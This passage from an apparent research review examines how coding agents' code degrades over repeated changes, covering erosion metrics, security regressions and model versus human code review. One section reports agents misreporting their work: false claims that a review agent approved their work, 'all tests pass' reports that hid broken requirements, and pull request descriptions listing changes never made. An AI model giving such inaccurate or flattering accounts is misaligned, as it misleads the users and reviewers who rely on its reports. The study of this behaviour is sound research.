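Strict scoring does exaggerate the problem. Suppose the search tool's first version mishandles an empty file. Unless the agent later fixes this fault, the same test fails at all five checkpoints, and the strict score is zero even if the work at the other four checkpoints is perfect. For GPT-5.5, ignoring the older tests nearly doubles the score, from 14.8% to 28.1%.

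However, the isolated score also fell, from about 26% at the start to about 7% at the end. These figures are calculated from the core score, which was 2.5 times as high as the isolated score at the start and 5.4 times as high at the end. Old tests can't explain the fall because the isolated score excludes them. An early fault can still make new tests fail, for instance if the search tool reports wrong line numbers in every language, but in that case the new feature doesn't work.

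Only 26% of the first versions passed every hidden test, so much of the poor strict score comes from faults that existed before the model extended the programs.

A checkpoint also becomes harder to pass when it has more tests, since one failed test fails the whole checkpoint. The pass rate for hidden functionality tests fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. This rate is probably the share of individual tests passed, because it ends up well above the core score. If so, the programs' behaviour got worse much more slowly than the checkpoint scores fell.

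These results don't show whether the later requests are harder. Searching code by its structure is clearly more difficult than searching for a word, and Orlanski and colleagues didn't have agents attempt the later checkpoints starting from a clean, correct program.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, made that comparison with a different set of tasks, first released as EvoClaw. They divided part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. In one condition, agents started each milestone from the code that the human developers had at that point. In the other, they started from human code only once and then kept building on their own changes.

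Agents scored over 80% on separate milestones. When they worked through the milestones in sequence, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%. The requests were the same in both cases, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from tests that fit the human code better than an agent's differently organised code. SlopCodeBench avoids this problem by checking only outputs.

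### What a score of 38% means

Deng and colleagues' score combines two measures:

recall = new tests fixed / new tests required

precision = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. Suppose an agent makes 10 of the new tests pass and breaks 18 of the old ones. Its recall is 10/17, or 59%, its precision is 11/29, or 38%, and its score is 46%, but 99.7% of the old tests still pass. A program with a score of 38% may therefore still mostly work, although even a few broken functions may matter a great deal to users.

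Performance fell on new features as well as old ones. An average score above 80% requires an average recall of at least 67%, but the best recall in sequence was 56%. Still, the agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate throughout the sequence. Precision levelled off, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents were weakest at preventing regressions.

The researchers also tracked individual tests as Claude Opus 4.6 worked, from the milestone where a test began to fail until the agent repaired the fault or the sequence ended. The share of failures carried over from earlier milestones grew as the sequence went on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the causes and attributed about 57% of the events in these chains of failures to faulty logic. Some faults stopped later tests from running at all, much as one import error hid others in the first versions of whole projects.

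Agents that read and searched the code more tended to score higher than others using the same software. The worst results came from agents that kept editing the same files and rarely ran tests. These are only correlations, and an agent may edit a file repeatedly because the program is already in a bad state.

### Regressions on the way to a fixed goal

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses real project histories. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and aims to reach one that is on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) later. An architect agent studies the tests that the old code fails and writes up to five requirements, then a programmer agent changes the code. The tests run again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later release of the benchmark with 226 tasks.

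Most of the 20 models avoided regressions from start to finish in fewer than a quarter of tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Each company's newer models always scored higher overall than its older ones, with the largest gains among models released in 2026.

The evidence that regressions become more frequent over time is weaker. They did so for 12 of the 20 models, close to the 10 expected by chance. SWE-CI may also be a poor test of this, because its agents work towards one fixed set of tests. That makes the task more like repairing a program to meet a fixed specification than responding to a series of new requests. As with repair, most of the progress came in the first four rounds.

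### Structural erosion and verbosity

Pass rates miss structural decay, so Orlanski and colleagues also measured two features of the code itself. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function or method *f* a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of source lines. CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions such as `if` statements and loops. Then:

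erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Take an invented version of the online shop with four methods:

| Method | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `checkout()` | 8 | 25 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| `register_user()` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `track_order()` | 5 | 9 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| `add_to_cart()` | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The total mass is 80. No method has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0.

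The user now asks for discount codes, gift cards and foreign currencies. Suppose the agent puts everything into `checkout()`, which grows to 64 lines and a complexity of 20. Its mass is 20 × 8 = 160, the mass of the other methods still totals 40, and erosion is 160/200 = 0.8. If the agent instead writes a separate method for each feature, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 5, the total mass is 140 and erosion stays at 0. Both versions can pass the same tests, but in the first, changing the discounts means editing the same long method that handles gift cards.

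The cut-off at 10 makes the measure change abruptly in small programs. Three more `if` statements in the original `checkout()` would raise its complexity from 8 to 11 and the program's erosion from 0 to 55/95, or 0.58, even if the method stayed the same length.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

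A line that does both counts only once. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as checking whether a list is empty just before a loop that would do nothing with an empty list.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the entry function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end, the agent had replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which handled seven options in two almost identical branches each.

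### Is human code any better?

Orlanski and colleagues ran the same measurements on 473 open-source Python repositories. The average erosion was 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' code, and the average verbosity was 0.19, compared with 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human repositories.

The difference between 77% and 53% is probably the most useful part of this comparison. Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that erosion grows five times as fast in agents' code, but the steps they compare are not equivalent. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a major feature to a small, new program, whereas a human step is the interval between two sampled commits, often in a large, mature program. Humans didn't attempt the 36 problems, so nobody knows how eroded their solutions would be after eight checkpoints.

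### Asking for cleaner code

Prompts can improve the structure considerably. Orlanski and colleagues tried two with three GPT models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other asked for a written plan before any code. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "solve the specification" | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 66.8% |
| List of habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 63.3% |
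| Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 67.3% |

The code started out cleaner, but it generally still got worse at about the same rate as before. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints when it had the list of habits to avoid.

The cleaner programs also passed fewer strict tests, so it is unclear how erosion relates to faults. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether a program's erosion predicted how well the agent would do at the next checkpoint, and found almost no correlation (-0.018). Nine versions of the measure, with different cut-offs and ways of counting size, gave similar results. The number of lines was a somewhat better predictor (-0.21), and it also predicted the cost of the next checkpoint better than erosion did (0.50, compared with 0.17).

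Pass rates fall and erosion rises in the same programs, but there is no good evidence that one causes the other. Eight checkpoints may be too few to reveal any damage from erosion. Agents may also cope with tangled code better than people do, in which case erosion would mainly be a problem for human readers.

Results for newer models also suggest that erosion and the number of checkpoints solved are largely separate. On Snorkel AI's list, Claude Opus 5.5 has an erosion score of 0.70 and 28 checkpoints solved at medium effort, compared with 0.50 and 25 at a much higher setting. The site's verbosity scores need some caution. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest, 0.16, but 83% of its lines are listed in the same row as matching a wasteful pattern, and under the published definition verbosity can't be lower than that share.

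Chen, Xu and colleagues found a similar structural weakness using other measures. On the SWE-CI tasks that models solved, 15 of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as naming rules and line length, better than the human developers had, but all 20 scored worse than the developers on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. The models also changed fewer lines than the developers. This seems to conflict with the high verbosity in SlopCodeBench, but the human changes include everything the developers did over several months, while the agents only needed to write enough code to pass the tests.

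### Security over ten rounds

Functional tests rarely reveal vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. If an extension removes a check on user input, the program still works for honest users.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten pieces of C and Java code in which analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o change each piece ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 versions. Nobody corrected the code between rounds. The versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each in the first round and 6.2 each in the last three.

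Shukla and colleagues' best-known result is that critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. This is hard to interpret because the original code had no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The comparison must start from a later round, but they don't say which one or give the counts behind the figure.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 single-file Python and Java programs. They also used GPT-4o, four kinds of prompt and ten rounds, which gave 96 chains of versions. In 43.7% of the chains, a scanning tool found more vulnerabilities in the last version than in the first.

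| Request | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Chains that got worse in Chen, Bian and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| "Improve" the code, without details | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

In both experiments, requests for new features did the most damage, and even requests for better security sometimes added vulnerabilities. When Shukla and colleagues asked for better security, GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own or added layers of protection that didn't fit together. The exact percentages in the last column are doubtful because none of the four corresponds to a whole number of chains. With 24 chains for each kind of request, 28.6% would be 6.9 chains.

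Larger programs also have more places for vulnerabilities. Shukla and colleagues found that vulnerability counts rose with complexity (correlation 0.64), so part of the increase may reflect the amount of new code.

Later models seem to do better. Chen, Bian and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, counting only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The number rose in 10.5% of the chains for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates aren't comparable with the 43.7%, which includes minor vulnerabilities. The average number of serious vulnerabilities per chain rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano but fell slightly for the other two models, so some of their chains must have improved.

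But a scanner can miss the damage. In one case, a request to simplify the code led the model to delete a function that checked user input. Two scanners missed this because the remaining code matched no known dangerous pattern. Chen, Bian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 review GPT-5-Nano's programs for such losses. It found more security problems than at the start in 12.5% of unprotected chains and in 20.8% of chains where a scanner had to approve every change. They suggest that passing the scan leads the model to make bolder changes. But if each group had 96 chains, the difference is only 20 against 12 and could well be due to chance.

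Their own system lists the functions and checks that security depends on and rejects any change that removes one. It reduced the rate to 2.1% but also blocked some legitimate changes.

Most of the alarming figures therefore come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, working on short programs with nobody checking the result. A user who reads each diff might notice that an input check has disappeared. Someone who builds a program entirely by prompting and never looks at the code is working under much the same conditions as these experiments.

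### When the changes settle down

Code can settle into a stable form when a model changes it repeatedly. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 short pieces of Java more readable, five times in a row. This is a form of refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. In the early rounds, the model renamed variables, split long methods and removed comments. After that, it changed less and less. The changes also tapered off when the researchers first removed comments from the code or replaced its names with meaningless ones.

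The main difference from SlopCodeBench is probably that the prompts didn't ask for new features. A model can finish making code readable, but each new feature adds code that has to fit into the existing program. This explanation would also fit the security experiments, where requests for features did the most harm. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o kept adding vulnerabilities when the prompt only asked it to improve the code, but "improve" is a much vaguer goal than readability, and GPT-4o is an older model.

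Even in this well-defined task, prompts that focused on names could make GPT-5.1 switch the same names back and forth, and a small number of changes in each round broke working code. Repeatedly asking for clean-ups can therefore damage a finished program even when no features are added.

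## Why do models leave their own faults unreported, and can they find them on review?

A coding agent usually ends its work with a short summary, which reads much the same whether the change is faulty or correct. In most cases, the model has probably not detected the fault. A model asked to review the change finds some of these faults, but in a November 2026 evaluation, even the strictest reviewer approved 45% of the wrong changes that had already passed their tests.

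### What agents tell their users

Suppose a model rewrites the address check in `checkout()` and drops the 100-character limit. Its summary may say only that the checkout now works, or it may describe the new check accurately but show no doubt about removing the limit. It may also make a false claim, such as that it added a test for long addresses when the diff contains no such test. Only this last kind of summary gives the reader something to check against the diff.

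SWE-chat is the best record of how often agents report their own faults in practice. Baumann and colleagues released it in April 2026 with about 6,000 sessions and 63,000 prompts, and the number of sessions had more than tripled by September. They conclude that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users typically find errors only when they inspect the output. In one session, an agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

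Neither conclusion rests on a direct count. The researchers measured uncertainty by how often Claude Code stopped to ask a question, which it did in about 3% of turns, but they didn't measure any doubt it expressed in its closing messages. The closest figure for how errors come to light is the 45.7% of prompts in which users objected to the agent's work by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Some of these corrections were made because users changed their minds, not because they found faults. A small language model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with human annotators on whether the user was objecting in only 79 of 100 prompts.

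Users can object only to what they notice. In SWE-chat, users objected about as often when agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code as they did in other sessions. But a scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the agent-written code, compared with 0.12 where people had written everything themselves. The kind of files involved may partly explain the gap, since a single rule about automated build settings produced a third of all the scanner's findings. SWE-chat leaves out sessions whose output the user threw away entirely, so it probably understates how often agents fail.

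Blatant misstatements seem to be much rarer than faults. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research lab Transluce, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

### Descriptions that don't match the diff

On a shared code base, the reviewer often starts from the description of a pull request. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

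score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope score compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file score drops if, for example, the description mentions tests but no test file changed. The task score drops if the wording doesn't fit the kind of task. In all, 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below the cut-off of 0.61.

The true share is probably higher. When two of the researchers checked 600 pull requests by hand, 74.2% of those with a low score were mismatched, but only 54.8% of the mismatched ones had a low score. Correcting for both gives 406 × 0.742/0.548 ≈ 550 pull requests, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The score also can't detect the fault in the `checkout()` example, because a description of a new 100-character limit can get a perfect score as long as the right files changed, whatever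 the new check does.

Gong and colleagues also categorized 432 pull requests whose descriptions at least partly mismatched the code changes. In 45.4%, the description included changes that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0% it omitted significant changes that the agent had made. Omissions are arguably worse in a program with many classes. If a summary mentions the new discount codes but not the renamed method in `ShoppingCart`, the reviewer has no reason to check the method's callers.

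Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the 406 pull requests whose descriptions clearly mismatched the code, compared with 80.0% of the others. Distrust of bad descriptions may explain less of this gap than it seems to, because GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 and maintainers merged only eight of those. Many of Copilot's were probably unfinished attempts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Excluding Copilot, maintainers accepted about 62% of the mismatched pull requests and 82% of the others.

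Most descriptions match their diffs, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found generally close agreement. But a change can be described accurately and still be wrong. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed agents' pull requests from 2025 after maintainers merged them. Within 30 days, 4.5% needed a fix that the researchers could trace to the original change, and the odds were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. The signals visible at the time of merging were almost the same whether or not a fix followed. The number of commits was a partial exception. Within a project, pull requests with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of a later fix. A high number of commits can reflect repeated repairs, but difficult tasks also take more commits.

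### Why the model doesn't mention the fault

One likely reason is that the model reviews its code with the same misreading that caused the fault. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted a fault of this kind in a function that calculates an aircraft's required fuel reserve. The function required 45 minutes of fuel for jets and 30 for piston aircraft, when the official rule is the other way round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the function five times, and each time it stated the swapped values as the official rule and approved the code. A model that gets the rule backwards would presumably write the same fault and then miss it on review.

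Models review slightly better in a new session than in the original one. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which reviews scored 28.6% in a new session and 24.6% in the original session, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. The small difference suggests that the conversation is not the main reason misreadings persist. However, the errors were planted, so the comparison shows the effect of the conversation but doesn't test whether a model can spot its own mistakes.

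Agents also tend to treat passing tests as proof of success, which is a weak inference even when the tests come from a project's own maintainers. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in its *Research Update* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the maintainers' tests for 38% of real issues. Human reviewers then checked a subset of the changes and found none ready to merge. The much newer Claude Fable 5 made the same inference when it reported that all 87 tests passed, although it had broken two earlier requirements.

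Training may be part of the reason models leave their own faults unreported. If training scores work by tests or by people's impressions, it rewards work that looks finished and gives no credit for admitting a fault that neither would detect. The evidence for this is thin. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is one safety researcher's account of agents that oversell sloppy work. The researcher often gives them large tasks whose results are hard to check, and acknowledges that working this way probably makes the problem more common and more visible. One would expect such training to do the most harm on these tasks, but hard tasks also produce more faults however a model was trained.

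Finally, a model may leave a fault unreported because it never saw the class or business rule that would reveal it. An agent can open a class it hasn't read, but searching won't help if nobody has written the rule down. When ChatGPT guessed at missing requirements in the shop study, the resulting code contained no contradiction that the model could have reported.

### Ninety patches that had passed their tests

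A separate review might catch faults that the first model missed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this on 90 patches (proposed code changes) that agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of every label classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

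Three Claude models from the 5.5 generation reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the whole code base and write and run their own tests, but they couldn't see the stricter tests.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
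| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

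An AI agent running Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. Shen also develops Trust My Bot, a related product that has an AI reviewer check each change. But the Opus part followed a plan the researchers registered in advance, and most of the data are public.

Adding a Haiku review caught more wrong patches than raising Opus from medium to high effort. Opus rejected 29 wrong patches at medium effort, 11 more than at low effort, but only one more at high effort. Haiku at high effort rejected five that Opus had let through at medium effort. Together the two reviews caught 34, compared with 30 for Opus alone at high effort, and cost about 10 cents instead of 12. They also raised more false alarms, rejecting up to 6 correct patches instead of 2. This comparison was made after the fact, from one review per setting, so it needs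 repeating.

The two models still missed mostly the same faults. If they had caught faults independently, both would have rejected about 14 of the same wrong patches (55 × 29/55 × 27/55). Instead, both rejected 22 and both missed 21. Shared blind spots could explain this overlap, but so could a mixture of easy and hard patches. A reviewer from another company might overlap less with Opus than Haiku does, though Shen and colleagues didn't try one.

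In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the comments described the defect that made it wrong. Opus at high effort described the defect for 36 of the 55 patches but rejected only 22 of those 36. It rejected another eight for reasons that matched the defect only partly or not at all. Language models judged whether the comments matched the defects, and no person checked their judgments. Even so, it makes sense to read the comments when a review approves the code.

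Some of these approvals may have been right. Opus 5.5 judged afterwards that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required what the stricter test checks. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches, or 35%. The patches were also hard to judge, because the benchmark's tests had already removed the more obvious failures. If one in six patches that pass such tests is wrong, a review by Opus at medium effort raises the share of correct patches from 83% of those reviewed to 91% of those accepted, which helps but still leaves 9% of accepted patches wrong.

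### Correct code that a model rejects

Older models had the opposite problem. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models couldn't run anything. On HumanEval, two of them did as follows:

| What the prompt asked for | GPT-4o: correct code rejected | GPT-4o: faulty code accepted | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: correct code rejected | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: faulty code accepted |
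|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Yes or no, with an explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| Explanation and a corrected version | 73.2% | 0% | 36.0% | 0.6% |

Asking for more detail made both models stricter, and GPT-4o became so strict that its rejections were little evidence of a fault. In about 48% of the mistaken rejections across all five models, the model reported a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that didn't exist. When the models correctly rejected faulty code, they nearly always described the symptom correctly, but they named the right kind of fault only 38–75% of the time. If a user pastes such an explanation into the next repair prompt, the model may try to fix the wrong cause.

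It is hard to say why Shen and colleagues' reviewers erred so much in the other direction. They were newer, they could run code, and they had instructions to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Running code probably helped. Of their 232 rejections, 216 included a concrete input and its result, or a command that showed the problem.

Jin and Chen also reduced mistaken rejections by running the original code and the model's proposed correction on the same tests, and overturning the rejection if the original was fine. On average, mistaken rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. But this procedure used the benchmark's own tests, and someone who already has good tests can run them on the original code. The gain would be smaller for a user without such tests.

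Repeating the review doesn't work very well. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 texts, ten of them code, each with five planted errors. One review found 2.6 of the five on average and reported 5.2 problems that matched no planted error. A second round, in which the reviewer also saw answers to its questions, brought the average totals to 3.0 real errors and 8.5 false ones. In half of the cases, the second round found no new real errors.

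The false findings included style suggestions and speculative worries about performance. A program matched findings to the planted errors by line number and keywords, so some findings it counted as false may have been genuine problems that nobody had planted. The second prompt also asked for new errors, which encourages a model to invent some. A fresh review without the earlier questions and answers produced even more false findings (9.7).

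### Faults that need a written rule

Zietsman's experiments give some idea of which faults a model reviewer can find. The first used five short functions with textbook faults, such as a loop that stops one step early or a leap-year rule that ignores centuries. Claude found every fault in every run. The later experiments used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function broke the convention that traders interpolate interest rates on a logarithmic scale. All five reviews missed this and flagged a sorting assumption instead.

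In the third experiment, four AI tools reviewed five functions, five times each, without a specification. The table shows how often they found the fault:

| What the function does | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Assigns a time to the right gas trading day | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
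| Checks the order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Validates a ship's identification number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Calculates an electricity bill | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The experiments are tiny. Claude proposed their design, and Zietsman chose the faults to test the idea that models miss unwritten rules. Tests written from the specifications caught every fault, but whoever wrote them knew where the faults were, so that result is weak evidence about ordinary tests. Small clues also affected the results. Amazon Q found the fault in the gas function in all five runs until Zietsman removed an unused import that hinted at it.

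Still, the pattern is plausible. Model review works well on faults that contradict common programming knowledge or something written in the code, such as a wrong comparison or a missing check that a comment describes. A different model can correct a rule that the first model got wrong, as Gemini did with the fuel reserve. But reviewers can't rely on any model to supply a shop's own rule, such as one that lets customers combine a gift card with only one discount code.

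When a rule is written down, a reviewer can compare the code with it instead of relying on what the reviewer already knows. Zietsman had to repeat the second experiment because the functions' descriptions originally stated the conventions, which let Claude make this comparison. Similarly, if a comment says that an address has 1 to 100 characters, a model can find that `checkout()` contradicts it by not enforcing the limit. A test for the limit reveals the fault without any review.

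The evidence is less direct for faults between classes. Shen and colleagues' reviewers had access to all of Django, and 44 of their 293 findings concerned interfaces between parts of the code. But none of these experiments measured how often a model finds a delocalised fault compared with one inside a single method. A written contract should also help with faults between classes, provided it is correct. If the specification says 1,000 characters where the shop's courier allows 100, the code and tests can both match it and the reviewer can find nothing wrong. Only a person who knows the courier's limit would catch the error.

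## How well do human reviewers find faults spread over several classes?

A person who knows how the shop should work can recognise faults that a model reviewer can't, but first has to notice them in the code. In controlled experiments, programmers who read up to a few hundred lines of Java mostly found between a third and two thirds of the faults. Faults spread over several classes were often among the hardest to find, though the evidence is less consistent than the first experiment suggests. All these experiments used programs written by people rather than by models.

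### Two classes that look right alone

Suppose the online shop starts to accept discount coupons:

```python
class Coupon:
    def __init__(self, percent):
        self.percent = percent

    def discount(self):
        return self.percent

class EcommerceApp:
    def total_after_discount(self, total, coupon):
        return total * (1 - coupon.discount())
```

`Coupon` stores a 10% discount as 10, but `EcommerceApp` expects 0.10. Both are normal ways to write a percentage, and each class is consistent on its own. Together they price a 1,000-dollar order at 1,000 × (1 − 10) = −9,000 dollars. A reader has to remember what one class returns while reading the other to find this delocalised fault.

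Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, argued that object-oriented code (code built from classes) is especially prone to this problem. One reason is inheritance, which lets a class reuse a parent class's methods and replace some of them. If `GiftCoupon` inherits from `Coupon` but has its own `discount()`, the call `coupon.discount()` can run either version, depending on whether `coupon` is a `GiftCoupon` when the program runs, so the reader has to check both.

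Splitting code into many small methods has a similar effect. Each method is easy to understand, but a single calculation may pass through five of them in three classes. Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, surveyed 13 software professionals by email. Twelve said the information needed to identify problematic faults was spread over several classes, and ten said inheritance caused trouble. Several complained that small methods made it hard to follow what a program does.

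Good style doesn't necessarily help reviewers. Under a well-known rule, each class should call only its immediate neighbours. Dunsmore points out that this reduces the number of classes each class depends on, but the reader still has to understand the same behaviour, now spread over more methods.

### Two hundred lines of a library system

The first experiment started with 47 third-year computer science students at the University of Strathclyde, 41 of whom completed it. The students had already programmed a library system in Java. They received about 200 lines of new code that let people reserve videos, along with a specification and a class diagram. They had up to two hours, enough to read 100 lines an hour, which was close to the rate the industry recommended. The code came in two versions with ten faults each, and the students received no instructions on how to read it.

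On average, the students found 6.3 faults in one version and 6.7 in the other. They took just under 80 minutes, reading about 150 lines an hour. The average student found only half a fault more after the first hour. The most successful students were also quicker than the least successful (71 minutes compared with 89).

To find nine of the 20 faults, students needed information from outside the 200 lines. Six of these nine were each found by half of the students or fewer. The other three were easier, because two clashed with the class diagram and with what students knew about libraries, and students could guess the third from the surrounding method. Of the 11 local faults, only two were as hard to find as those six.

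The detection rates average 76% for local faults and 51% for delocalised ones. But no reviewer noticed one very subtle delocalised fault, which was in both versions of the code. It was a loop that deleted items from a list while stepping through it, which can make the loop skip items. Excluding this fault raises the delocalised average to 65% and closes more than half of the gap.

A more typical example is in `purge()`, a method that removes expired reservations:

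```java
// Faulty: compares today's date with a whole reservation
if (today.after((Reservation) reservations.elementAt(i)))

// Correct: compares today's date with the reservation's date
if (today.after(((Reservation) reservations.elementAt(i)).getDate()))
```

The Java compiler accepts the faulty line because `after()` takes an object of any kind. If the object isn't a date, `after()` returns false, so `purge()` never removes anything. To notice the fault, a reader has to know what `after()` compares, what the list contains, and that a `Reservation` has a `getDate()` method. Half of the students with this version found it. The fault closely resembles ChatGPT's mistake of passing a whole `ShoppingCart` to `Order`, and it shows that Java's type checks don't catch every mismatch between classes.

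Most students seem to have read the code from top to bottom. This made it harder to find a misplaced call to `purge()`, since the method came later in the code. Only six students found that fault, five of them late in the session.

None of the harder faults was in a method shorter than five lines, so if small methods make faults harder to find, it is probably because readers have to follow the calls between them.

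### Three ways to read the code

Dunsmore, Roper and Wood then developed three reading techniques for object-oriented code.

The first is a checklist of 18 questions. The reader begins with the classes that depend least on others. For each class, the reader first answers questions about inheritance and the constructor, such as whether the constructor gives every field a meaningful value. The reader then checks each method in turn, including whether it uses all its parameters and returns the right value and type. The last questions are about the class as a whole, such as whether it overrides inherited methods where it needs to. Any "no" indicates a possible fault. The questions should come from records of past faults, because a generic list may cover the wrong things.

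In the coupon example, the question about return values might make a reader wonder whether 10 is right, but the reader wouldn't know from the question to look in `EcommerceApp` for the answer.

In the second technique, systematic reading, the reader writes a short description, or abstraction, of each method. The reader again starts with the classes that have the fewest dependencies, and within each class with the methods that have the fewest. The reader has to trace and understand every call to another class, then describe what the method returns and changes, given its inputs and the object's earlier state. The reader compares this description with the specification and keeps it to use when another method calls this one. For `discount()`, the description might be "returns a percentage, so 10 means 10%", which the formula in `EcommerceApp` contradicts.

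In the third technique, the reader follows a use case, a description of something a person does with the program, through the classes. In the airline booking system that the students inspected, one use case was cancelling a seat. The reader turns the use case into scenarios: the cancellation succeeds, the booking doesn't exist, or the flight leaves today. For each one, the reader writes down the expected result and follows the calls from object to object on a diagram, checking the code of the class under inspection whenever the calls reach it. At the end, the reader compares the result with the expected one. For example, a method called `isEarlierThanTomorrow()` should return false in the first scenario and true in the third.

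A reviewer who traced the purchase of a 1,000-dollar laptop with a 10% coupon through the code would expect a total of 900 dollars but get −9,000 dollars. However, this technique doesn't cover code that no scenario reaches.

### What each technique found

An experiment with 64 students compared systematic reading with unguided reading. Systematic readers took longer and found slightly more faults on average, but the difference in faults found was not statistically significant. Collectively, the systematic readers found every fault, including some that all the unguided readers missed.

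The next experiment compared all three techniques, with 23 students using each. They had 90 minutes to inspect code with 14 faults, eight of them delocalised.

| Technique | Faults found (of 14) | False reports | Minutes taken | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 3.4 | 72 | 6.1 |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 3.2 | 77 | 4.8 |
| Use case | 5.7 | 2.9 | 82 | 4.2 |

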